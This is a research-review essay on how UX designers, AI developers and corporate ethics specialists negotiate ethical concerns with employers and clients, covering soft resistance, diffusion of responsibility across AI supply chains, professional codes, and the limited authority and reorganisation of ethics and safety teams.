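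Britney, a user researcher, worried about people whose employers had bought her company's software. They had to use it for about 90 per cent of their working day and could not choose another product. She wanted them to be able to do their jobs well and not have a horrible time, but she knew this would not persuade the product managers, so she told the managers that the product might attract bad publicity and damage trust, which was the company's "number-one value". Software engineers also present ethical concerns as business risks.

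Wong's later paper, *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals’ Values Work*, sorts such tactics by their goals. Some, like Britney's, make a value visible to colleagues who would otherwise overlook it. Others make room for designers to address values in their ordinary work. For example, Nova, a senior designer, was working on a tool for online community moderators. The product team planned to interview only moderators, but Nova argued for talking to the people they moderated as well. A third kind tries to change how the company operates. Nova's group proposed adding workplace culture to the objectives its part of the company used to measure success, and the people who heard the proposal seemed receptive.

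One objection to soft resistance is that it leaves the employer's goals unchanged. Britney could appeal to the company's reputation because unhappy users might complain in public. If users had suffered without complaining, she would have had few arguments that appealed to the product managers. Wong accepts part of this criticism and calls the tactics partial, because they often rely on the industry's own assumptions, such as the idea that ethical improvements should also make business sense.

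Designers who argue in their employer's terms may also start to think in those terms. Laura, a researcher at an educational technology company, noticed that a student who had signed up for an interview attended Diné College, on the Navajo Nation. She wanted to hear from more students at tribal colleges, but a colleague in marketing said there were too few to justify the expense. Laura first thought this was cynical, then decided it was true, and considered studying rural students instead because they made a better business case. Another reason, and a respectable one, was that she did not want the company to claim it could solve problems it could not. But she had originally been concerned with Indigenous students, and research on rural students in general could easily miss what was particular to them.

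On the other hand, a better product helps people whatever the company's motive, so Britney's users would benefit just as much if the managers cared only about publicity. Nova's proposal to judge managers partly on workplace culture also went beyond the product, because it would change the company's goals a little.

Open authority can fail too, and unlike soft resistance, it needs the employer's permission to continue. Before she objected to the border client, Francine had belonged to a team that checked whether disabled people could use her company's products. The team could block a release until the designers fixed a problem. Some designers resented this and called its members the "accessibility police", and one complained of having to design for the "lowest common denominator". The company then made the reviews voluntary and reduced the team to giving advice. Wong thinks the team lost its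 power partly because it failed to seem helpful. Politeness might not have saved it, however, since its decisions imposed extra work and limits on other people.

Persuading colleagues is tiring, though. Nova did a great deal of unpaid work on diversity, raised the same points repeatedly and said that most of the time nothing happened. Nova also had to hide anger and stay patient with colleagues. If people like Nova leave or give up, whatever they achieved by persuasion may not last. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024), a study of UX professionals, recommends that such tactics "add up to something larger" and suggests that lasting change may have to come from above. Wong has since argued for building infrastructures that support ethical work, which would make it depend less on each designer's persistence.

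The objection is therefore strongest when a harm is profitable. James could tell the start-up that its pricing was unsustainable as well as dangerous to users. If the pricing had been certain to be profitable, he could have argued only that it was dangerous, and he would have needed a client who cared about that or the authority to turn the work down.

### How far personal and professional values overlap

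Professions have values of their own, and people may hold them sincerely. Designers may therefore not always bring their values from home and defend them against the job, as James's story might suggest. Prock and colleagues asked 20 experts in data visualisation whether their ethical values ever influenced the charts they made. Most said yes emphatically, and one wondered whether anybody had answered no. These answers show that personal values affect the work, but not that they agree with professional ones, because a designer's values also influence a project when they cause a quarrel with the client.

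Personal and professional values seem to overlap most when they concern what makes a good chart. Honesty, which is both a personal virtue and a professional standard, came up in 18 of the 20 interviews. At least two of the experts had withdrawn from consulting jobs partly because someone wanted to twist the data to fit a story chosen in advance. Another had refused to cut off the bottom of a chart's vertical axis, which makes small differences look large, explaining that sooner or later somebody would ask who had done it. Personal honesty, professional standards and fear for one's reputation are all reasons to refuse to make a misleading chart, so one cannot tell from a refusal which mattered most.

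The experts disagreed more about neutrality. One aspired to "disappear" from the work and present only the data. Another was trying to make an argument and did not want to be as objective as possible. The second expert also imagined working for the US government and knowing where immigration officers would go next, and felt "100 percent" morally responsible for telling people who could warn others. Government employees are ordinarily obliged to keep such information confidential, so the expert's personal values would override the role in this case. But the expert did not hold that job, which made it easier to say they would risk it.

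Professional standards can also guide people who have taken a job that conflicts with their values. One expert suggested that they can still do the work as honestly and objectively as possible. This limits the harm that a designer does through bad work, but an accurate chart can still serve a harmful project. Another expert, who had misgivings about a project when it was too late to pull out, advised designers to be "super strict at the beginning" about whom they work with. The Danish consultancies also made their largest ethical decisions at the beginning.

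These experts had an average of 19 years' experience, and they included professors and people who had written books on ethical data visualisation. They can probably choose their projects more freely than most designers. Prock and colleagues did not compare what the experts said with what they did, and recommend following designers through real projects to make that comparison. When Gray and Chivukula watched John at work, he was frustrated by the chat service's intrusion on candidates' privacy, but he did not address it.

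## AI developers and the limits of their responsibility

John left the chat service alone because his agency's contract did not cover it, and many people who build artificial intelligence reason similarly. They recognise that their systems can harm people, but they think preventing that harm is the job of the client, the user or whoever works on the software next. If they are sincere, their role has shaped their ethical boundaries by determining which problems they consider their own, without changing their values.

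### To whom developers assign responsibility

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia who developed AI products and services. Seven worked mainly in universities, seven in the public sector and seven in private companies, though many had moved between the three. Their projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Like Gray and Chivukula, Orr and Davis did not define ethics for their interviewees.

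All 21 practitioners considered ethics an important part of their work, but they assigned much of the responsibility for it to others. Several started with the law. One public-sector practitioner said that an organisation using data first asks whether something is legal, while whether it is ethical is "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Where the law was vague, practitioners relied on their employers. One described their company as "highly, highly ethical" but could not remember what its motto stood for. Practitioners also deferred to clients, who for Orr and Davis include senior executives and the companies that fund academic research. One consultant said they would advise clients and refuse to break the law for them, but "ultimately, it's up to the client".

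Once a product was in use, practitioners passed responsibility to its users and to the machine. One compared AI developers to gun makers, who supply a tool but do not decide whom to shoot. An academic imagined a medical system whose error killed a patient, and expected to argue that the developers had analysed the risks properly and that accidents sometimes happen. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, a 2019 study, had already found that developers left the main responsibility to users, however responsible they felt themselves. At least one developer of anti-trafficking software also leaves the main responsibility to users.

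Clients told the practitioners what to build but rarely understood the algorithms well enough to say how, so the practitioners had to use their own judgement to make the technical decisions. Some worried about this. One admitted that they often made trade-offs "naively", guided by their own experience, without understanding what the choices would mean for other people.

Decisions about what to build are hard to separate from decisions about how to build it. One private-sector practitioner described executives who tell their data scientists to maximise profit. The data scientists turn this into a target a computer can pursue, such as the number of clicks, and the company's advertisements end up on a neo-Nazi website whose readers click on them often, although nobody wanted to support neo-Nazis. The practitioner blamed senior managers for giving no clear direction. That seems fair, but the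 executives did not understand the model, and only the data scientists were in a position to notice that maximising profit had come to mean advertising wherever people click.

Developers can legitimately share responsibility with legislators and clients, who make decisions that developers cannot. They evade responsibility when they rely on somebody who lacks the knowledge or power to deal with the problem. Blaming the machine is the clearest example, since a machine cannot answer for anything. Programmers who use AI to write code can now blame it for their own work. In *What Should I Do?* (2026), a study of how software engineers want AI to behave, 95% of participants in one phase thought a rule about crediting AI's contributions was relevant to their work, but only 81% wanted to adopt it. One participant feared that labelling the code would invite the excuse "not my fault, AI wrote that!"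 and weaken accountability.

### How building in parts divides responsibility

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers at companies, universities and open-source projects. They connect the engineers' views of responsibility with modularity, the practice of building a large system from separate components. A programmer can use a component by knowing what goes in and what comes out, without understanding how it works inside. This saves a great deal of effort, but it also divides the knowledge needed for an ethical judgement, because the maker of a component may not know what it will be used for and the buyer may not know how it was made.

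Widder and Nafus give the example of a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant. They spoke to engineers in positions comparable to those in such a system, though they did not interview everyone involved. The engineers' remarks show how each could leave the ethics to someone else.

The detector might begin as academic research. One university researcher, who had found a general way to make models more accurate, called its possible uses "potentially endless". His only concerns about the project were the general ways people can abuse machine learning. Another engineer compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes. He said he did not know how he could prevent the harm if a customer used the pipes as gun barrels, "because I didn't make the gun".

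An open-source project then turns the research into a trained model that anyone can download. An engineer who built a translation demonstration from ready-made parts was working at a similar stage. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, because he had not written it. He also did not think it was his job to deal with biased translations, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He placed the final responsibility on the client who put the service into use.

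Next, a contractor adapts the model to the plant's cameras. The purpose is now obvious, but the engineers may never meet the customer. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Finally, the plant installs the system, and its managers might later use the cameras to time workers' breaks. They may assume that the makers have tested the detector on people of different builds and skin colours, and they have no easy way to check. *AI Supply Chains*, which models these arrangements mathematically, found that explanations of how a system reaches its results pass imperfectly from one company to the next, which can cause misunderstandings. Everyone from the researcher to the plant's managers can therefore believe that someone else has examined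 the system, when nobody has. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. Within a single company, too, sharing responsibility among many roles or teams can make it impossible to identify anyone who is answerable, according to *No One to Blame* (2026).

Companies also use their distance from suppliers to disclaim responsibility for how the components they buy are made. *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) compares OpenAI with Nike. OpenAI disclaimed responsibility for the pay and conditions of people who filtered traumatic material for ChatGPT, on the grounds that a subcontractor employed them. Nike had at first responded to reports of sweatshops in the same way.

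Job descriptions make it easier to leave ethics to others. One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed did not think about responsible AI at work because nobody had given him time for it. A user researcher left his company's ethics assessment to the engineers because "it was not my role", although he talked to customers and thought he might have something to add. Other teams gave the assessment forms to contractors, and some companies employ staff specifically to handle ethics.

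Developers could see their connection to harm more clearly away from work. Acquaintances asked one developer, who had helped build general-purpose AI software, whether he was getting people killed by drones. He wondered how far he was involved, but admitted, "You can't say it's not true because it is true." He knew about the harm and cared about it, but his job gave him few occasions to think about it.

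### Whether makers can foresee uses

Developers often say in their defense that they cannot foresee how others will use a general-purpose component. This argument assumes that people are responsible only for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. It is strongest when the harm comes from a combination of components. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that some risks arise only from interactions between several companies' technologies, so they may not appear until the finished system is in use. A developer who tests one component thoroughly could still miss them.

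But a developer can foresee a kind of use without knowing who the user will be. The maker of a face detector, which finds faces in a picture, cannot know which shop or police force will adapt it, but can expect somebody to try to identify the people it finds. One team in Widder and Nafus's study removed parts of its tools that would have made identification too easy. Customers could still train a recognition system themselves, but with more work. Widder and Nafus recommend asking what a component makes easier or harder, instead of whether its maker has full control. If Ruth's firm had bought its software from a team like this, adding face recognition to its shop cameras would have cost more, and her manager might not have asked for it.

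Companies can also act after they have sold a product. One participant's employer cancelled a contract with a customer whose unethical use of the team's software had been widely reported. The participant thought the company acted because a bad reputation would reduce its profits. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but regretted not having had a chance to take part in it. In both cases the company had knowledge and power that the developer lacked, so an employee can usually argue more convincingly than the employer that they could not have known.

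Companies also have some choice about how much they know about their users. One offered the same software as an open download and as a version that required an email address. A participant preferred to collect addresses so that the company could stay in touch with its customers. Another participant knew all his team's clients and was confident that none did anything harmful, but he expected to lose track of users if the software went public and gained 10,000 of them. Open release has benefits, especially for people who cannot pay, so a company may be justified in giving up this knowledge, but its ignorance is then partly the result of its own choice.

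One developer discovered a harmful use by watching the videos a client had sent her team for what it called "object tracking". They showed garment workers who were at work from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would have recorded their rests as time spent doing nothing. In a form of soft resistance, her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest and the project ended. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person on the team who watched the videos. Her colleagues could truthfully have said that they did not foresee the harm, but only because watching the videos was not part of their job.

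*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated user mainly responsible. By this standard, the power plant's managers would bear most of the responsibility for timing workers' breaks. The contractor would share it if the managers had explained their plan or asked for a timer. The academic researcher would bear very little. Although this is a proposal for regulators and not a moral theory, it fits the evidence better than the claim that makers of general-purpose components are never responsible for their use.

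### How much power developers have

The defence also depends on whether developers could have done anything about a harm they did foresee. Forty AI developers from around the world, interviewed in 2022, described more power than the accounts above suggest. Seventeen said they could pause a project or withdraw a component from use while someone investigated a possible harm. Another thirteen said they could take the problem to their managers, and seven said they could do neither. The interviewer did not ask the other three. Seven interviewees described cases where developers had stopped a project for ethical reasons, and three said they would intervene even without permission.

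Many of the forty respondents agreed with the Australian practitioners that algorithms are neutral tools and that ethical questions arise from how they are used. But they felt freer to act than the practitioners Orr and Davis interviewed, who felt bound by employers and clients, and Widder and Nafus's engineers, who often thought that harms were beyond their control. The questions they were asked may explain much of this difference. For example, a developer may have the authority to withdraw a camera system that fails to notice intruders at night, but no say over whether a client may use it to time workers' breaks. The forty also said that developers have less authority once a system is in use, and that a junior developer should report a problem and leave the decision to someone more senior. With a deadline approaching, they might also do less than they said they could.

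The interviews also differ on whether developers recognise the ethical choices they make. Orr and Davis describe people who knew that their technical decisions affected others and worried about it. Several of the forty described such decisions, including how much fairness to give up for safety when adjusting a model, but only occasionally called them ethical. Orr and Davis may have missed similar cases because they analysed the passages in which practitioners talked about ethics or morals, and a developer who didn't recognise a choice as ethical would not have described it that way.

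Formal authority is not enough if a developer lacks the means to use it. Bennett's doctoral thesis, *Transmuting values in artificial intelligence*, draws on interviews with 24 practitioners. It found that moral and intellectual values motivated them, but that limited hardware, the culture of their field and gaps in their knowledge of ethics restricted what they did.

### Whether a professional code can set limits

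Doctors have a professional duty to their patients that does not come from the hospital's managers. A similar duty might help developers to resist an employer or client. But when the interviewer asked the forty developers what their occupation was for, they most often answered that it depended on the industry. A developer would pursue health at a medical company, justice at a law firm and perhaps only accuracy at an arms manufacturer. On Hardimon's definition, a role's obligations depend on what the role is for, so if AI development has no purpose of its own, developers' obligations will depend on the purpose their employer supplies.

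Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI development with medicine because many of the ethical principles that companies and public bodies had published for AI closely resembled those of medical ethics. He doubts that they will work as well, for four reasons:

- Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and have a formal duty to act in patients' interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and those in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders.
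- Doctors have debated for centuries what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history.
- Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, including ethics committees and decisions in earlier cases. Developers must often work out for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires.
- A doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise. Software engineers in most countries do not need a licence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, two of computing's largest professional bodies, can expel members but cannot stop them working.

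Rani and colleagues also found that people building AI lacked frameworks and resources for applying responsible practices, so the shortage of practical methods seems to have persisted.

Hospitals need money and many companies develop medicines for profit, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. He also accepts that medical ethics has failed badly at times, and that abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States led to stronger rules. This history makes his comparison less discouraging for computing, because it suggests that medicine's standards came partly from laws and reforms that other occupations could adopt. He recommends considering licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps beginning with facial recognition for the police. But he also warns that professional codes focus on individuals and leave their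 employers' business models unquestioned, so a code for data scientists would not change an executive's order to maximise profit.

In a 2018 experiment, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the ACM code of ethics affects decisions in software work. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems, and told some participants to consider the code when deciding what to do. The instruction had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group. Because the participants were answering questions about invented problems, Mittelstadt goes too far in citing the experiment as evidence that the code has little effect on day-to-day decisions.

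There is a good case for codes despite this result. The two groups may have given similar answers because the control group already agreed with the code, or because the code was too general to settle the problems. More importantly, nobody in the experiment risked anything by ignoring it. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. Developers do notice enforceable rules. Nearly half of Widder and Nafus's participants brought up privacy laws or similar requirements in their industry or company.

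A code may also help someone who has already decided to object. If Francine could have cited a professional duty not to work for the border client, as well as her personal values, the chief officer would have needed a different answer. But without a licence at stake, he could still have told her to do her job.

### How developers' values compare with the public's

Weak professional standards would matter less if developers already wanted what the public wants. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 AI practitioners, 743 people chosen to match the US population, and 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Removing those who failed attention checks left 140, 516 and 607 respondents.

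Respondents chose the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. They then rated some of the values in situations such as a clinic predicting disease or a streaming service recommending films, and said which should take priority when two conflicted. In the public sample, 76% put safety among their top five. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also rated the values modestly lower overall. When values conflicted, the groups mostly agreed, for example by putting privacy before performance.

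These differences do not show that working in AI makes people care less about ethics. Women and Black respondents gave higher ratings, and their smaller numbers in the practitioner sample explained about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely as the public to describe themselves as liberal, which explained about 27% of the difference over fairness. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict lower ratings, though one might expect it to if technical training reduced concern. But most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, and a single survey cannot rule out selection effects.

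Roberts and Zarrin used the same twelve values in their interviews to find out why practitioners chose as they did. They gave each of the eleven agent builders three situations, with ten questions in all, and made the problems progressively harder. In one situation, an AI agent assigns jobs to a company's field workers and gives some of them more work than others. Interviewees then learned that customers were using its recommendations to help decide bonuses and dismissals. Next they learned that the agent favoured men, younger people and people without children, because it prioritised workers who would accept irregular hours. Finally, they learned that some workers had taken their complaints to the press. At each step the interviewer asked whether the new information changed the person's answer.

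Since most interviewees seldom argued from these values, Roberts and Zarrin sorted their answers into three frameworks, or habits of reasoning:

- In customer-centred reasoning, people appealed to the law, the needs of the business and the customer's right to choose. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"
- In design-centred reasoning, they looked for technical safeguards and human oversight. Another software engineer wanted the agent to make suggestions and a person to make the final decision.
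- In ethics-centred reasoning, they appealed to fairness or the good of society, even where the law demanded nothing. An applied scientist thought AI should meet a higher standard than human intelligence.

Most participants relied mainly on one framework. Roberts and Zarrin suggest a link with their jobs, because technical staff often favoured design-centred reasoning while product and project managers were split between customer-centred and ethics-centred reasoning. They warn that eleven people are too few to establish this, and their examples suggest the link is weak. One product manager gave ethics-centred answers to eight of the ten questions, another was usually customer-centred, and a third was consistently design-centred. The two software engineers also disagreed. Some of these differences may reflect duties, since two product managers can do quite different work, but personal values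 and training could also have a large influence.

The interviews also show that the same rating can reflect different reasons. One engineer may protect privacy because the law requires it, and another because they think it wrong to spy on people. Both could give privacy the highest score in a survey like Jakesch and colleagues', but if the law changed, only the second would still have a reason to protect it.

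## Ethics specialists inside technology companies

Many developers regard ethics as somebody else's job. Some companies employ ethics specialists, with titles such as researcher, engineer or programme manager, who look for ethical problems in the company's products and try to get them fixed.

Appointing ethics specialists is a common proposal for helping other employees who clash with their employers. For *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'*, Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues (2022) held three online workshops in 2021 with 19 people who worked with AI but were not ethics specialists. Two had left jobs over ethics. One thought the company was exploiting "the ignorance of our customers". The other spent about six months trying to stop an employer from relying on flawed research, and resigned when that failed. Many others said that their organisations cared only about what was legal. Ryan and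 colleagues recommend ethics officers and committees that employees can take concerns to, as well as independent ombudsmen outside the company. An ethics officer would help only if they could achieve more than the two people who resigned.

### What specialists do and what they can block

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. These specialists tested whether products worked equally well for different groups of users, looked for harmful outputs, advised on fixes and kept records of their company's models. Their teams were usually part of the product or engineering divisions, so they often worked in the same division as the people whose work they examined.

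Product managers decided what to build and when to release it. Specialists therefore had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because measuring it demands little of a product team, while fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, one applied scientist brought in before a major launch was told that there were three months left and that "it doesn't matter what you find".

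Some companies give specialists more power. Product teams there must submit risk assessments and test results, and named reviewers approve each stage of a release and can require essential changes before they do. But only a small minority of participants in a similar study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), described a formal review like this. Ruth, the privacy reviewer who must sign off on every product before it ships, would have more authority than most real specialists.

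Ethics specialists who lack the authority to impose their decisions bargain with product teams. Before the release of one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team continued to allow them because it considered this an important selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

### Seeking support from product teams

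Ali and colleagues call ethics specialists "ethics entrepreneurs" because they must win support for new practices they cannot impose. The researchers interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former specialists, along with four who worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may miss people at the most secretive employers.

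Most specialists found their colleagues agreeable. Dave, who worked on user safety, would find out who had the most influence in a product team and make sure that person heard his results. Ayesha had to remind engineers about their part of the work without reminding them too often. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. UX designers practise the same soft resistance, but the company pays these specialists to raise ethical problems.

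Teams that had welcomed ethics specialists tended to lose patience with them before a launch. Sam recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Specialists could change a design more easily if they saw it early, but teams often consulted them only after training the model.

Specialists also struggled to express their work in numbers. Companies judged teams on measures such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on keeping people on its platform had to look for proof that leaving harmful activity alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Engineers reasonably asked what score a model needed on a fairness test, perhaps 80% or 85%, since even willing engineers need to know when the work is done, but specialists often had no answer.

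Some managers saw no need for specialists. Siva, a director at a large company, had never consulted its fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely arose because the company was well managed, though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of it for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that specialists may have less reach than their own accounts imply.

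Ethics work also has low status. Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on interviews with 75 technologists, many of whom regarded ethics questionnaires as a chore to complete before a release. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete the release steps for one product. Her colleagues then left those steps to her for every later product.

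### Reorganised and dispersed teams

Specialists who rely on persuasion need relationships with colleagues, and reorganisations break these up. The intern who looked for evidence of harm had three bosses in three months. Companies also move or close the ethics teams themselves. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed in 2023 lost their jobs before or after the interview. At about the same time, Microsoft laid off one of its ethics teams and said it had moved people from the central team into product teams. A specialist inside a product team may learn of its plans sooner, but may also report to a manager whose launch they want to delay.

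In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to identify risks in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, also mentions fears about the team's access. The move did not in itself make the team smaller, but people who assess a model need to see it before release.

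OpenAI reorganised its safety work in the same summer. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, wrote that one executive would run both research and safety. That could give safety staff more influence over research, or leave nobody senior to argue for safety when the two conflict. In August, Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described a report that the company had broken up the team that assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

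These teams worked on security and catastrophic risks, while many of the specialists interviewed in 2023 worked on fairness. The changes at Google and OpenAI show that companies are still moving such staff around and changing whom they report to. Two companies are too few to show whether the industry employs more of these specialists than it did in 2023.

### Who bears the risk of objecting

Other engineers can also suffer personally for objecting, but specialists have to consider objecting as part of their ordinary work. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to have to tell teams to "pull the plug" on a product just before launch. If the company ignored a serious problem, he might have had to become a whistleblower, and he saw nothing that would protect him.

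Ali and colleagues trace this risk to the lack of formal procedures. If every product needs an ethics review, a reviewer who delays a launch is following the rules. Without that requirement, the delay looks like a personal decision to obstruct colleagues, whose promotions may depend on launching on time. Specialists are therefore obliged by their role to raise problems, but have little of the protection that people usually have when doing their job.

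Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds bore most of this risk. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves. She felt that she had to speak up about problems across the company as well as in her team. Some of the replies reminded her of racist and misogynistic internet forums, but she felt unable to shut them down and had to answer diplomatically. She therefore seems to have been more likely both to speak up and to meet hostility when she did. Ali and colleagues did not compare dismissals or promotions between groups, so their evidence for the pattern is what people told them.

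Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics. She left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove her name from it. She says Google fired her, while the company says she resigned.

A similar dispute has since arisen at OpenAI. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the dismissed researchers expect other safety staff to become afraid of raising concerns. OpenAI defends the dismissals, but even if it had good grounds, colleagues who do not know the details may become more cautious.

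### Whether specialists lower their boundaries

Ethics specialists learn which arguments persuade product teams. Ahlawat and colleagues found that teams listened when a problem might break the law, make the product worse or cause a public scandal. A single lawyer who said a regulation required a change could overrule any number of unhappy executives. But one manager said there was "virtually no way" to get a fairness measure done if it would harm the product and there was no near-term legal risk.

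Many specialists therefore narrowed their requests before making them. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to release. One engineer wanted a social media platform to promote more local content about civic life. The product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not affect its main targets.

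Specialists who ask less of their companies may have lowered their own standards, but there is good evidence that some had not. Some said openly that they used the language of business to win people over. Others were frustrated when their teams moved to legal compliance. One complained that the team was now doing the right thing for the company and "not for the people" who would use its products. This frustration suggests that their own standards had not fallen to the company's level.

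Ethics specialists' behavior when they gain power also suggests that they wanted more than they usually requested. During scandals, elections and public unrest, companies gave them more control over products, and they used it to make larger changes. One engineer built an emergency measure for handling sensitive content and then developed it into a broader project. However, an emergency can also justify measures that would be excessive at other times.

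Other specialists, however, sincerely equated ethical AI with a product that works accurately and consistently for each user. By that standard, a surveillance tool that works equally well on everybody may present no ethical problem. Another specialist agreed with releasing a new technology that was bound to make mistakes, and might do some harm, because the company had described it as experimental. The job may have lowered these specialists' standards, since someone who spends years on the problems a company is willing to fix could gradually stop thinking about the rest. But they may have held these views before they were hired, and the company may even have chosen them for that reason.

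The applied scientist who had three months to examine a product does not fit either account. The scientist was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, yet thought product managers should make the final decision because they also had to consider cost and usefulness. The scientist still saw the harm but believed their own role was to report it. Russell defended a similar division of labour in the case of Linda Keen, the nuclear regulator, but Parliament was there to weigh the considerations she left out. A product manager with a launch date, by contrast, has a strong incentive to underweight the scientist's findings.

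Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they could not tell whether people had changed their minds or whether those who already held these views were more likely to be in the job. The frustrated specialists, at least, had probably kept their earlier boundaries.

### Which topics a team may discuss

People may also hold back concerns from their own teams. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied "license to critique", the freedom people feel to raise ethical objections in a group. They took the term from research on corporate environmental standards, which found that a standard can make some criticisms legitimate while tacitly ruling out others. A fairness checklist, for instance, makes it easier to ask whether a system treats men and women equally, but it may make it seem irrelevant to ask whether the system should be built at all.

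The researchers recruited 16 people from three company teams and a group of activists concerned with policing and prison technology. One of the company teams assessed the ethics of other people's products. Participants said that discussion at work stayed within a "scope" that was often unwritten. Colleagues could avoid discussing a problem without denying it existed, by calling it an unlikely "edge case", looking only for harms with a technical solution, or leaving it to the person responsible for ethics. When someone at one company raised the effect of large language models on the climate, the response was that management had told them to use the models. Even a member of the ethics assessment team had worries, prompted by dystopian fiction, that she would probably not mention in a formal review.

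Who was present also mattered. One participant would discuss the exploitation of workers with her peers but not in front of managers. A woman without an engineering background doubted her own judgement when she disagreed with an engineer who had been at the company for 20 years. But members of the team that took part alongside its manager said they could speak freely.

Each group then spent an hour and a half playing a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?*, which one of the researchers had helped design. One card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players respond with cards that name a kind of user or an unexpected event, such as a blind customer or a plague of locusts, and discuss the harm that might follow. In individual interviews afterwards, 15 of the 16 participants compared the game with their usual discussions.

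During the game, they talked about a wider range of harms, including effects on society that no single product team could fix, and voiced thoughts their teammates had not heard before. One man told his colleagues for the first time that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator, although the team often discussed safety. A woman who had talked about AI replacing workers with only some of her teammates found that others thought more broadly than she had expected.

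People spoke more freely in the game because what they said had no consequences, but this also made the game unlikely to change a product. One participant had seen invented scenarios work well in ethics training, but said that people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that games are more useful for finding allies than for changing products. But they did not follow the teams back to work, so they could not check whether those allies later acted together.

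### Moral stress

Training people to notice ethical problems can make their work harder if they have no power to solve them. Moral stress is the strain of seeing an ethical problem at work without the means to deal with it. Management researchers define it more exactly as anxiety and unrest caused by uncertainty about whether one can meet one's moral obligations. Nurses, for example, experience it when lack of time or a hospital policy prevents them from doing what they think is right.

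Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025), in *Why do we do this?*, found moral stress among technologists in the government of a major European city. The city had no shareholders and had spent five years working to put its manifesto on responsible data use into practice. One researcher spent five weeks working with two technical teams and attended meetings online before and after. The study focuses on a team of five that built prototypes and kept using the city's ethics tools.

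The city's own ethics specialists had designed these tools as a workshop. A team first states what its project is for and whom it should help, then connects the project to the manifesto's values. It scores itself on each value, lists the risks and chooses ways to reduce them. Teams are expected to repeat the exercise for later projects, and one member becomes the "Ethics Owner", who keeps the process going.

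Nadine, a data scientist, took this on in addition to her normal job. She turned ideas from the workshops into tasks on the team's list, because the team would not otherwise set aside time for them. She sometimes added details to make an idea practical, such as specifying that a designer should help. Her colleagues appreciated this and shared some of the burden, but she disliked the title "Ethics Owner" because it felt "heavy".

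The team had more trouble with problems it could not turn into tasks. It had built a computer vision model to measure the usable width of pavements, which would help people in wheelchairs. It then realised that the city could use the same model to fine people for badly parked bicycles or misplaced flowerpots, even if they blocked nobody. Paul, an AI specialist, remembered thinking, "Should we even do this?" Nadine worried that another project, a route planner for people with limited mobility, might reduce the pressure on other departments to make the city itself more accessible.

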